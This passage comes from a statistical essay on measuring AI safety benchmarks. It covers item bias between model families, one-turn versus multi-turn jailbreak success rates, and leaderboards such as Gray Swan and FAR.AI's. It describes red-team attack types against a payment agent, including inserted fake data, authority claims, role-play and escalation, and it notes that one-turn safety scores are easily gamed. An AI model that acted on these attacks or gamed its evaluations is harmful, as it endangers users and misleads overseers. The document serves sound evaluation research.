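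The top sum is 3.2 + 4.2 + 2.7 = 10.1 and the bottom sum is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 3.1, so α is 3.26. Among models with similar one-turn scores, R's odds of holding firm are about three times F's.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 to convert it to its own scale. Here that gives −2.35 × ln(3.26) = −2.78, and the minus sign means the item is harder for group F. ETS treats values between −1 and 1 as negligible. It calls DIF large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and statistically significantly greater than 1. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, examined how strict these rules are and how many test-takers they need.

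The item in the table barely counts as large. The 95% interval for −2.78 runs from about −4.8 to −0.8, and no published safety study has close to 60 models from each of two families. One such item also has little effect on a ranking. R models hold firm 23 percentage points more often than F models on this conversation, which would move the gap between the families by only 0.23 points on a test of 100 goals. Many items would have to favour the same family to reorder models that are not already close.

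### Differences that depend on the trait

The odds ratios in the table are similar in every band, a pattern called *uniform DIF*. In *non-uniform DIF*, the size or direction of the difference depends on the trait, and the Mantel–Haenszel method can miss it completely. Suppose R models hold firm in 4, 10 and 16 of 20 cases in the low, middle and high bands, while F models hold firm in 10 of 20 in each. R models do much worse than F models in the low band and much better in the high band, but both sums are 7.5, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

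Logistic regression can detect both kinds. It predicts the log-odds of holding firm from the matching score S and the group G, which is 0 for R and 1 for F:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) explains that β₂ tests for uniform DIF and β₃ for non-uniform DIF. If we number the bands −1, 0 and 1, the example that the Mantel–Haenszel method missed has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −1.39.

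For the original table, β₂ is about −1.20 and β₃ is about −0.17. The margin of error on β₃ is about 1.1, so these data are consistent with uniform DIF but can't rule out a large interaction. A family with unusually erratic replies would have a flatter item response curve, which would produce non-uniform DIF.

### What to match models on

Both methods depend on the score used for matching. Wallin and Huang show how a bad choice of score can move DIF from one item to another. In their example, people with equal traits have the same chance of passing three of five items whichever group they are in, but the other two items favour the focal group. The table shows the focal group's log-odds advantage when a researcher anchors on sound items and when they wrongly anchor on item 5.

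| Item | Anchored on items 1–3 | Anchored on item 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

When item 5 is the anchor, the three sound items appear to disadvantage the focal group, and the group's estimated average trait rises by 0.8 to compensate. Both columns predict exactly the same responses, so more data can't show which is right. Differences between items are safer to interpret because they are the same in both columns. For example, item 4 favours the focal group by 0.6 more than item 1 does.

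Sustained pressure creates the same ambiguity because the format may itself change the models' resistance. Suppose every F model has a δ one unit lower than R models with the same one-turn trait, and no goal is unusual. If the tester matches models on one-turn scores, every conversation shows large DIF against F, about −2.35 on the ETS scale for items with a discrimination of 1. If the tester matches them on results from the other conversations, all the DIF disappears. A study can report both analyses, since matching on one-turn scores shows where a one-turn ranking is misleading, and matching on sustained scores identifies the goals on which F models do worse than their overall results under pressure would predict.

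A noisy one-turn score can also create DIF where none exists. If two families differ in their average trait, then models with the same observed score still differ in their expected true traits, by

(1 − reliability) × difference between the family averages

With a reliability of 0.9 and a difference of 1, the leftover gap is 0.1. The saturated test with 200 goals described earlier had a reliability of about 0.2, which would leave a gap of 0.8, or about 1.9 on the ETS scale. A tester could then report large DIF on every conversation just because the one-turn test was too easy. Under the simplest item response model, where all items have the same discrimination, matching on a total score that includes the item under study avoids this problem. But a one-turn total doesn't include the conversation under study, so it is better to estimate the traits and the DIF together in one statistical model.

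### Anchors and purification

Testers rarely know in advance which items are sound enough to serve as anchors, but they can try to find them through *purification*. The tester checks every item using a matching score based on all the items, removes the flagged items from the score, and checks every item again, repeating the process until the list of flagged items stops changing.

The method is partly circular because bad anchors affect which items get flagged, and the flags determine the next anchors. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that even one item with DIF among the anchors can make the results misleading. Wallin and Huang add that a list that has stopped changing isn't necessarily correct. They also describe a method that needs no chosen anchors, which sets the scale to minimize the total size of the DIF across all items. In their five-item example,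 this recovers the correct column, but only because most of the items are sound.

Zhang and colleagues had problems with both purification and the Mantel–Haenszel method when they compared safety prompts across languages. Purification removed every candidate anchor, because a prompt that behaved consistently in one language often did not in another. The Mantel–Haenszel method produced no result for about 32% of prompt-language combinations, because too many bands were empty or nearly empty. It also put nearly all the prompts in the "large" category, because the category thresholds suit much smaller differences than those produced by changing the language.

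They instead used the 40 prompts that appeared to have the least DIF as approximate anchors, and tested this choice on simulated data. When half the simulated prompts had DIF, with as many made easier as harder, only 4% of the chosen anchors had DIF. When all the DIF made prompts harder, 60% did, which is worse than choosing at random. Sustained pressure could easily make half the goals harder and none easier, so a study of it shouldn't rely on the data alone to choose anchors. It is safer to choose some beforehand for a stated reason and check whether the conclusions hold with different anchors.

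In adaptive conversations, which share only an opening request, a flag may just mean that the attacker was better at attacking one family.

### Hundreds of items at once

With a 5% threshold, a test of 398 sound items would produce about 20 false flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, likewise notes that when a test flags only about 5% of its items, many of those flags may be errors. A stricter threshold removes some of the errors but also misses some real DIF.

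The conversation in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.01, well above the 0.0005 that a Bonferroni correction for 100 conversations requires. Dhar and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is below 0.05 × k/n, where k is that item's place in the list and n is the number of items.

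### Developer differences on HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied these methods to safety data to find out whether HELM Safety measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four component tests that might measure it were saturated, with average pass rates of 92–94%, so they analysed the fourth, HarmBench, using results for 81 models on 398 items. A model passed an item only if both AI judges gave its reply a perfect score. Of all the results, 67% were passes.

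The items are 199 standard requests, 99 contextual requests that come with a longer background text, and 100 requests for copyrighted material. The researchers fitted statistical models with different numbers of traits to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits. They measured prediction error with log-loss, where lower is better. The last column shows the log-loss as the typical probability that the statistical models gave to the actual result.

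| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait; items differ in difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One trait; items differ only in difficulty | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| One trait; each item also has a minimum pass rate | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two unnamed traits | 0.287 | 75.1% |
| Three named factors: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77.3% |
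| Seven factors, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The drop in log-loss from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the benefit of using three factors. The one-trait version that scores 0.470 does much worse than the simpler version below it, which it could match by giving every item the same discrimination. This suggests a problem with how it was estimated. The best one-trait version scores 0.322, and three factors still beat it in all five splits.

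Copyright items account for much of the difference. The copyright factor correlates at 0.45 with the standard factor and 0.60 with the contextual factor, while the standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text in training. When they removed the copyright items, separate standard and contextual factors still predicted better than a single trait in all five new splits, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

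They then tested for family DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel–Haenszel method with three ability bands and logistic regression as a check. To set a strict cutoff, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no DIF and recorded the largest value in each. They flagged an item only if its value exceeded 95% of those maximums. The last column of the table uses a weaker cutoff, which an item with no DIF would exceed 5% of the time.

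| Items and matching score | Mantel–Haenszel flags | Logistic flags | Mantel–Haenszel, weaker cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 398 items together | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Standard items (199) | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Contextual items (99) | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Copyright items (100) | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Almost all the flags disappear when the researchers match models within each item type. To see how a mixed score could cause the flags, suppose a test has 300 ordinary requests and 100 copyright requests. Model A passes 80% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the copyright ones, and model B passes 70% of each. Both pass 280 items, so a method that matches on the total treats them as equals, even though A does better on ordinary items and B on copyright items. If one developer's models tend to resemble A and another's B, many items will show family DIF. For copyright items, matching models on their copyright scores removes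 it.

The same result could also arise if one developer's models really are worse at handling long background texts. Those models would get low contextual scores, and the method would match them with the other developer's weaker models, so the difference would disappear from every contextual item. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching within types can hide real differences between developers. When they divided the items by kind of harm, two cybercrime items kept their Mantel–Haenszel flags and four had logistic flags.

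The disappearance also depends on the strict cutoff. Under the weaker cutoff, 50 items still stand out after matching within types, compared with about 20 expected by chance. With 21 and 11 models, many of them closely related, the method can detect only very large differences. An item like the one in the worked example would need an odds ratio above roughly 5.5 to stand out if tested alone, and above roughly 28 after a Bonferroni correction for 398 items.

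A comparison of closed and open models shows how DIF differs from an ordinary gap in scores. The 48 closed models passed 77.6% of the items and the 33 open ones passed 50.7%, yet the strict cutoff flagged no items, which means that no single item favoured the closed models by clearly more than their overall scores would suggest.

HELM sends these requests without sustained pressure, so the audit can't show which families weaken when a user persists. But it does show why a HarmBench total is a poor score for matching families on conversations about, say, fraud. Two families could have the same total because one refuses more fraud requests and the other reproduces fewer song lyrics.

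### Ranking models without the flagged items

A researcher can see how much family DIF affects a ranking by ranking the models again using only the items with the least DIF. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) did this for five capability benchmarks, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. They chose the items using models from one set of uploaders and ranked models from another set, so no model's own results affected which items it was scored on.

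The new rankings agreed closely with the old ones (τ between 0.90 and 0.95), but many pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other switched order.

| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Close pairs reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
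| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The last column gives the median across 1,000 random sets of the same size and mix, which Zheng and Yang drew for each benchmark. This comparison is needed because any shorter test will reverse the order of some pairs of models with close scores. On WinoGrande, removing high-DIF items made no more difference than removing items at random.

Part of the effect on the other four benchmarks is unrelated to model family, because close pairs from the same family also swapped ranks about 10 percentage points more often with the low-DIF items than with random items. The increase was another 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. No family gained from the low-DIF items on every benchmark.

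These results come from hundreds of models answering capability questions, so the percentages may not carry over to safety tests. But the method would work for a set of scripted conversations, given enough models. For example, if GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini swap places only when the test includes a few particular goals, a buyer should find out what those goals are before concluding that Mini is more resistant.

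### One family of attacks in APort Vault

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) provides the clearest case of a format effect confined to a few items. People competing for prizes wrote 4,371 attacks on an AI agent that could make payments in a simulated bank. Uchibeke replayed them against 14 recent models in two ways, sending either the attacker's last message alone or the whole sequence of messages. The table covers the three settings in which the agent could pay only approved recipients. An attack succeeded if money went to anyone else, so it could be scored from the bank's records without a judge.

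| Type of attack | Last message only | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted fake data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Six other types combined | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

Across all attack types, the success rate is about 14 times higher with the whole sequence. Without the fake-data attacks, it is only about twice as high, based on 9 successes in one format and 18 in the other. A single figure for the effect of multi-turn pressure would therefore reflect the fake-data attacks and misrepresent the other types.

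The fake-data result also depends on very few attackers. Nearly all the successes came from 103 closely related attempts in eight sessions, each with one participant. Uchibeke therefore calculates margins of error by resampling whole sessions. A different group of competitors might have produced no such attacks, or many more.

The two formats also differ in content. Only 532 of the last-message tests (38 attempts on each of 14 models) included the fake data, which suggests that in the other 65 attempts it came in an earlier message that this format left out. But the missing data doesn't explain the whole effect, because the attempt succeeded in only 1 of those 532 tests, compared with 111 of 1,441 when models received the full sequence.

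These attacks succeeded at least once against seven of the models and never against the other seven. The vulnerable ones include all five models from Chinese developers but only two of the nine from American developers. The results can't show whether this is family DIF, because only ten last-message attacks succeeded in more than 39,000 tests, too few to match the models on a one-turn trait. A reader would also think of grouping the models by country only after seeing the results, so the grouping would need a test on new attacks. An input filter partly protected GPT-6 Astra, one of the seven models with no successful attacks, by blocking 538 of the study's requests before they reached the model.

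Uchibeke founded a company that develops software to block unauthorised payments, and the study's main finding is that this software works. The comparison of formats uses only the tests run without the software, and others can recalculate it from the released data.

### From a flag to a cause

Wallin and Huang stress that a flagged item should be inspected but isn't necessarily unfair. In a safety test, the same odds ratio could result if a model family did worse on a conversation because its training neglected that kind of harm, because the script works especially well against its way of replying, or because the judge misreads its typical refusals.

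Reading the items sometimes reveals the cause. Native speakers who checked Zhang and colleagues' prompts found six serious mistranslations among those with the largest shifts. One request about hot-wiring a car had become a request about warming it up. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in shifts, so most shifts had some other cause.

Inspecting high-DIF items does not always reveal what sets them apart. Zheng and Yang had two AI models label 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar low-DIF items for ten content features, without telling them which group each item came from. No feature was reliably more common in either group. Separate sets of models produced similar DIF patterns, so the DIF was not just noise.

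A tester can narrow down why models differ on an item by changing it and retesting the same models. If one model family gives in unusually often at the third turn of a script, the tester can reword that turn, move it earlier or send it in a new conversation, and have people recheck the judge's verdicts. If the difference disappears when only the wording changes, that suggests the wording caused it. A difference that persists through all the changes is more likely to reflect how the family handles that kind of harm.

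## Deciding which score to use and report

A study that runs one-turn and sustained tests on the same goals can have four outcomes for any pair of models. The outcome affects whether a tester can skip the more expensive sustained test next time and what anyone can claim about the two models.

| Finding | Can the one-turn score stand in for the sustained test? | A claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
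| Same order, and one trait predicts both scores | Yes, for ranking similar models | "A resists these requests better than B, whether users ask once or persist" |
| Same order, but some goals shift for one model | Only for the overall ranking | "A is ahead overall, but B holds out better on fraud when users persist" |
| Different order, within noise | Unknown | "These tests can't separate A from B" |
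| Reliable reversal, with a model-specific shift | No | "A is safer against single requests, B against persistent users" |

Even if one trait predicts both scores, the one-turn test shows only how models rank under pressure, not how often they fail. In *TAF-MED*, the ranking hardly changed over three turns, but unsafe advice became far more common. A regulator who wants to keep failures under pressure below some limit has to measure them under pressure. It is also hard to establish that a single trait predicts both scores, because a study of 15 models can easily miss moderate shifts in ranking.

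If the ranking changes on only some goals, the overall score can mislead a buyer with a particular use in mind. Suppose that under pressure model A leads by 10 points on 90 goals and trails by 30 points on the 10 goals about fraud. Model A still leads by 6 points overall, but a bank should probably choose model B, after retesting both on more than ten fraud goals.

When noise could explain the difference between the two rankings, the buyer can treat the models as tied and choose on price, or pay for more data. More data can be expensive, because a tester needs about 1,200 independent conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure rates of 12% and 16%.

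When the two tests reliably rank models in different orders, the tester should publish both scores and not average them, since an average could make two very different models look equal. The reversal may involve only a few models, as it did in *TAF-MED*.

### Matching the test to the user

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes users who want harmful output from users who mean no harm but ask about something risky, such as the right dose of a drug. A one-turn score suits either kind if they would accept the first answer, like a curious teenager who asks one bad question and drops it.

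Accidental misuse can also last several turns, as it does in *TAF-MED*'s medical conversations. A company building a health chatbot should therefore test with scripted conversations, even if it expects no attackers.

The relevant score for assessing risk from a determined attacker comes from tests under sustained pressure, preferably with adaptive attacks and a stated number of attempts. Such an attacker may also be able to switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that people refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest model available. If so, moving from second to first place in a ranking would do little to reduce overall misuse, though it would still matter to a company whose customers can use only the model it has chosen.

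Most services have both kinds of user. If s is the share of harmful requests that come from persistent users, a model's overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × one-turn rate + s × sustained rate

In Cisco's data, GPT-5.4 has attack success rates of 2.74% in single-turn tests and 24.68% in multi-turn tests, while GPT-5.4 Mini has rates of about 9.6% and 12.18%. GPT-5.4 is the safer choice if less than about 35% of harmful requests come from people who persist. If each success by a persistent user does ten times as much damage, the break-even share drops to about 5%. These figures only illustrate the method, given the doubts about Cisco's two sets of goals. But a buyer who can make a reasonable guess about their users can choose a model without deciding which test measures "real" safety.

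### One-turn tests as a first screen

The best argument for keeping one-turn tests is that they require few replies and anyone can repeat them. In the four-condition study proposed earlier, the single attempts account for 20,000 of the 320,000 replies. Every model gets identical items, and the tests don't use an attacking model, which would make results incomparable from year to year when it was updated.

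Testers can reduce the number of replies further by choosing items adaptively. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) chose each model's next item based on its earlier replies. Their method picks the item with the most Fisher information, a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's estimated chance of a safe reply. This favors sharply discriminating items that the model has an even chance of passing. On every benchmark where a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test was attainable, the method reached it with at least 80% fewer replies. Adaptive selection gives up the advantage of testing every model on the same items, but the researchers also built fixed subsets for all models, with reductions of 80% to 99.8%.

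A bad one-turn score can also be enough to reject a model. If the sustained test opens with the same requests and counts a failure at any turn, a model that gives harmful replies to 30% of plain requests will fail at least about 30% of the time in the sustained test. A buyer whose limit is below 30% therefore doesn't need to run it.

A good one-turn score is much less informative. The test omits the behaviour a determined attacker relies on, and a developer can improve the score by training on plain refusals alone. Anthropic notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that models' scores for resisting fixed attacks correlate closely with their general capabilities, while their scores for resisting dynamic attacks correlate much less. A newer model might therefore move up a one-turn ranking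 largely because it is more capable.

Recent models also cluster near the top. On the Anthropic red-team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied were safe on more than 95% of items. Item response theory spread those 67 over a range of 1.19 to 6.06 on the trait scale, which the researchers present as extra resolution. Some of this resolution is real, because the statistical model takes account of which items a model failed. But the benchmark has 1,000 items, so raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 already distinguished a model with 43 failures from a model with one. The trait scale stretches such differences, but it can't reliably show that a model with one failure is safer than a model with two.

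One-turn tests are therefore good for rejecting weak models and for detecting when a new version has become worse at refusing plain requests, but they are a poor way to rank the models that remain.

### Checking a stand-in on models left out

A developer who wants to rely on one-turn scores can test whether they predict sustained results for models left out of the fitting. We can try this on a small scale with the published *TAF-MED* rates for eight models. For each model, we calculate the average shift in log-odds from first-turn to any-turn rates among the other seven, apply it to the left-out model's first-turn rate, and compare the prediction with its measured any-turn rate. We then rank the predicted rate among the other models' measured any-turn rates to get the model's predicted place.

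| Model left out | Predicted unsafe rate | Measured unsafe rate | Place, predicted → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 68% | 35.6% | 3 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 49.0% | 3 → 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 58.8% | 3 → 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 74.2% | 4 → 4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 76% | 86.6% | 5 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 97.2% | 4 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84% | 80.8% | 5 → 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 90.6% | 7 → 7 |

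The predictions miss by 14 percentage points on average. Ignoring the one-turn score and guessing the average any-turn rate of the other seven models would miss by 20, so using the score reduces the error by only 6 points. The predictions rank the left-out model correctly against another model in 48 of 56 comparisons. Half of the eight errors come from Gemini, which the method places fourth but which finished last.

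A stricter trial leaves out all of a developer's models together. It also runs the sustained test twice, because no substitute for that test can predict the noise in its results.

If the only input is one overall one-turn score, fitting a rising curve can improve the predicted rates but not the predicted order, because any rising curve keeps the models in the order of their one-turn scores. Predicting a reversal requires more inputs, such as separate scores for different harms, a set of harder single requests or a few short conversations.

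Spagliardi and colleagues provide a good template for such a trial. They held out ten models, used the rest to choose items and fit the curves, and calculated the rank correlation between the short and full tests on the ten. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits, which is sensible because a single correlation of 0.90 among ten models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98. But their task was easier than predicting behaviour under pressure, because the short test's items came from the full test and the two therefore shared some of the same lucky and unlucky replies.

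A buyer may care less about rank correlation than about how far the one-turn winner falls short of the best model under pressure. In *TAF-MED* the gap is zero, because Grok 4.3 scores best on both tests. In Cisco's data it is 3.3 points, which is within the noise. On the adolescent-safety benchmark, which is scored from −2 to +2, the one-turn winner scored 0.65 in conversation, while another model scored 1.31.

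The same kind of check works for a cheaper attacker. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and recorded the goal as complete in October. That supports using the automated system to find weaknesses in those safeguards. To rank models from several companies with it, a tester would also have to show that it puts them in the same order as human attackers do.

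### Public rankings in late 2026

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims that measurement supports. She points out that someone who can pick the capital of Laos from four options may not be able to name it unprompted. Her questions are useful for three current rankings: *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan; the index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis; and FAR.AI's leaderboard, whose method is described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

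| | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones | Cost of finding an attack that works on over 75% of goals in a domain |
| Main harms | Chemical and biological weapons, ranked separately | Cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, weapons | Chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats |
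| Attacks | One-turn and multi-turn, pooled | Common adversarial techniques in one of five tests | Fixed combinations of known methods, some with fixed follow-ups |
| Models | 54 | 56 | 4 current flagships in July 2026 |

In November 2026, Gray Swan reported chemical and biological scores of 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures support the claim that an attack from Gray Swan's collection is less likely to break Astra than Neon on one try. They don't show whether Astra's lead comes from one-turn or multi-turn attacks. Suppose model A fails 1% of one-turn attacks and 9% of multi-turn ones, while model B fails 4% and 6%. With equal numbers of each attack type, both score 5%. Adding one-turn attacks to the pool would put A ahead, and adding multi-turn attacks would put B ahead. Publishing the two rates separately would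 show how the models compare on each type of attack.

The tracker also lists results from Gray Swan's public attack competitions, where an attempt is one user message. In the figures listed with its November 2026 competition, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) broke a model at least once. A reader worried about persistent attackers would want to know, for each model, the share of participants who broke it at least once.

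The Artificial Analysis index is meant to help people choose models. It gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful replies. If refusals made up 70% of the score, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 93.3, while a model with 95% on both would score 95. The index therefore supports claims about how well a model balances the two. For claims about resistance to misuse, the refusal rate, which Artificial Analysis also charts, is more relevant, and the adversarial test is more relevant still.

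The index's scores depend on how each model is accessed as well as on the model itself. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. The scores therefore fairly reflect what a motivated person could do with each model. But a closed model's lead over an open one may come from the developer's safety classifiers, and a company running the open model could add similar ones.

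Timm and colleagues ask how hard it is to find an attack that an unskilled person could reuse. They screened 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an experienced tester in three rounds, and kept those that worked on more than 75% of the goals in at least one domain.

| Model | Reliable attacks found, random | Reliable attacks found, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
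|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The gap between the top and bottom pairs is far too large to be chance, and the ranking stayed the same under the researchers' other ways of estimating cost. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied. None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but the true share of reliable attacks could still be as high as 0.4% for either model.

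The ranking doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live model because of their cost, though they say these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. Adaptive attacks could therefore reveal a gap between the top two models, with either one ahead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor, "not a clean bill of health".

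The judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter in practice. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly marked 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the goals to have an expected score of 75%, so the counts of reliable attacks are probably too low. The human check also covered only one of the four ranked models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used earlier models from the other three developers. That is unlikely to matter when one model has hundreds of reliable attacks against it and another has none, but it could affect the order of models with similar counts.

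Conley and Chang propose a manual review before release for any model whose one-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. In their data, this rule flags eight of 15 models, including the three Nova models, whose rates fell. The rule is simple and would have flagged GPT-5.4, but it can't replace the sustained test because applying it requires that test's result.

It also uses percentage points, which makes it least sensitive to the models with the best one-turn scores. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose fivefold without triggering a review, while Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on triggered one with a change in log-odds about half as large (0.89 against 1.72). Two models with large but equal gaps may also keep their order, so a review of a ranking should compare the gaps of each pair.

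Their other proposals are easier to support. They want developers to publish success rates for each broad type of attack, and buyers to ask vendors for both one-turn and multi-turn rates, or to commission a multi-turn test if the vendor has none. They also want reports to label results that are based on little data. In their study, most pairs of model and subject had only five attacks, so the success rate for each of those pairs could only be a multiple of 20%.

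According to Anthropic's guidance, calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a particular set of evaluations, and the claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as asking whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. Under sustained pressure, that input is the whole conversation so far, so a developer who claims that a new version is safer should specify which conversations were tested and who wrote the user's side.

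### An entry for one model

A leaderboard could give each model an entry like the invented one below. The bracketed ranges are 95% intervals from resampling the goals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model C, version of 3 November 2026; default temperature, reasoning on, provider's filters on |
| Goals | 200 on fraud and cybercrime; two people confirmed that each is harmful |
| Fresh attempts, same request | ASR@1 4% (2.5–6%); ASR@5 9% (6–12%); ASR@10 12% (8–16%) |
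| Scripted conversation, five turns | 14% at any turn (10–18%); 8% at the final turn |
| Adaptive conversation, five turns | 22% at any turn (18–26%); 13% at the final turn |
| Hazard by turn, adaptive | 4%, 5%, 6%, 5%, 4% |
| Adaptive rate by attacker | 15%, 20%, 31% |
| Adaptive rate by attack type | Role-play 27%; gradual escalation 20%; rewording 19%; 600 conversations each |
| Judge error on this model | TPR 90% (100 harmful replies); FPR 0.3% (600 safe replies) |
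| Missing replies | Attackers refused in 2% of conversations; model C returned nothing in 1% |
| No reliable difference from | One attempt: models D, E and F. Adaptive conversation: model E |

A reader can use such an entry to check the headline figure of 22%. Its interval allows only for a different choice of goals, and the three attackers' rates spread more widely than that, so a fourth attacker's rate could easily fall outside it. The judge's false alarms probably add about one percentage point to the figure. But two false alarms in 600 replies are also compatible with a false positive rate of 1.2%, which could add almost five points.

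The last field replaces a rank because ties between models can overlap. Suppose three models have failure rates of 10%, 14% and 18%, and a difference has to exceed 5 points to be reliable. The model at 14% is tied with both of the others, but the model at 10% is reliably safer than the one at 18%. Ranking them first, second and third would overstate the differences, and calling all three tied would hide the reliable one. Statisticians often give each model one or more letters, here a, ab and b, and count two models as different only if they share no letter.
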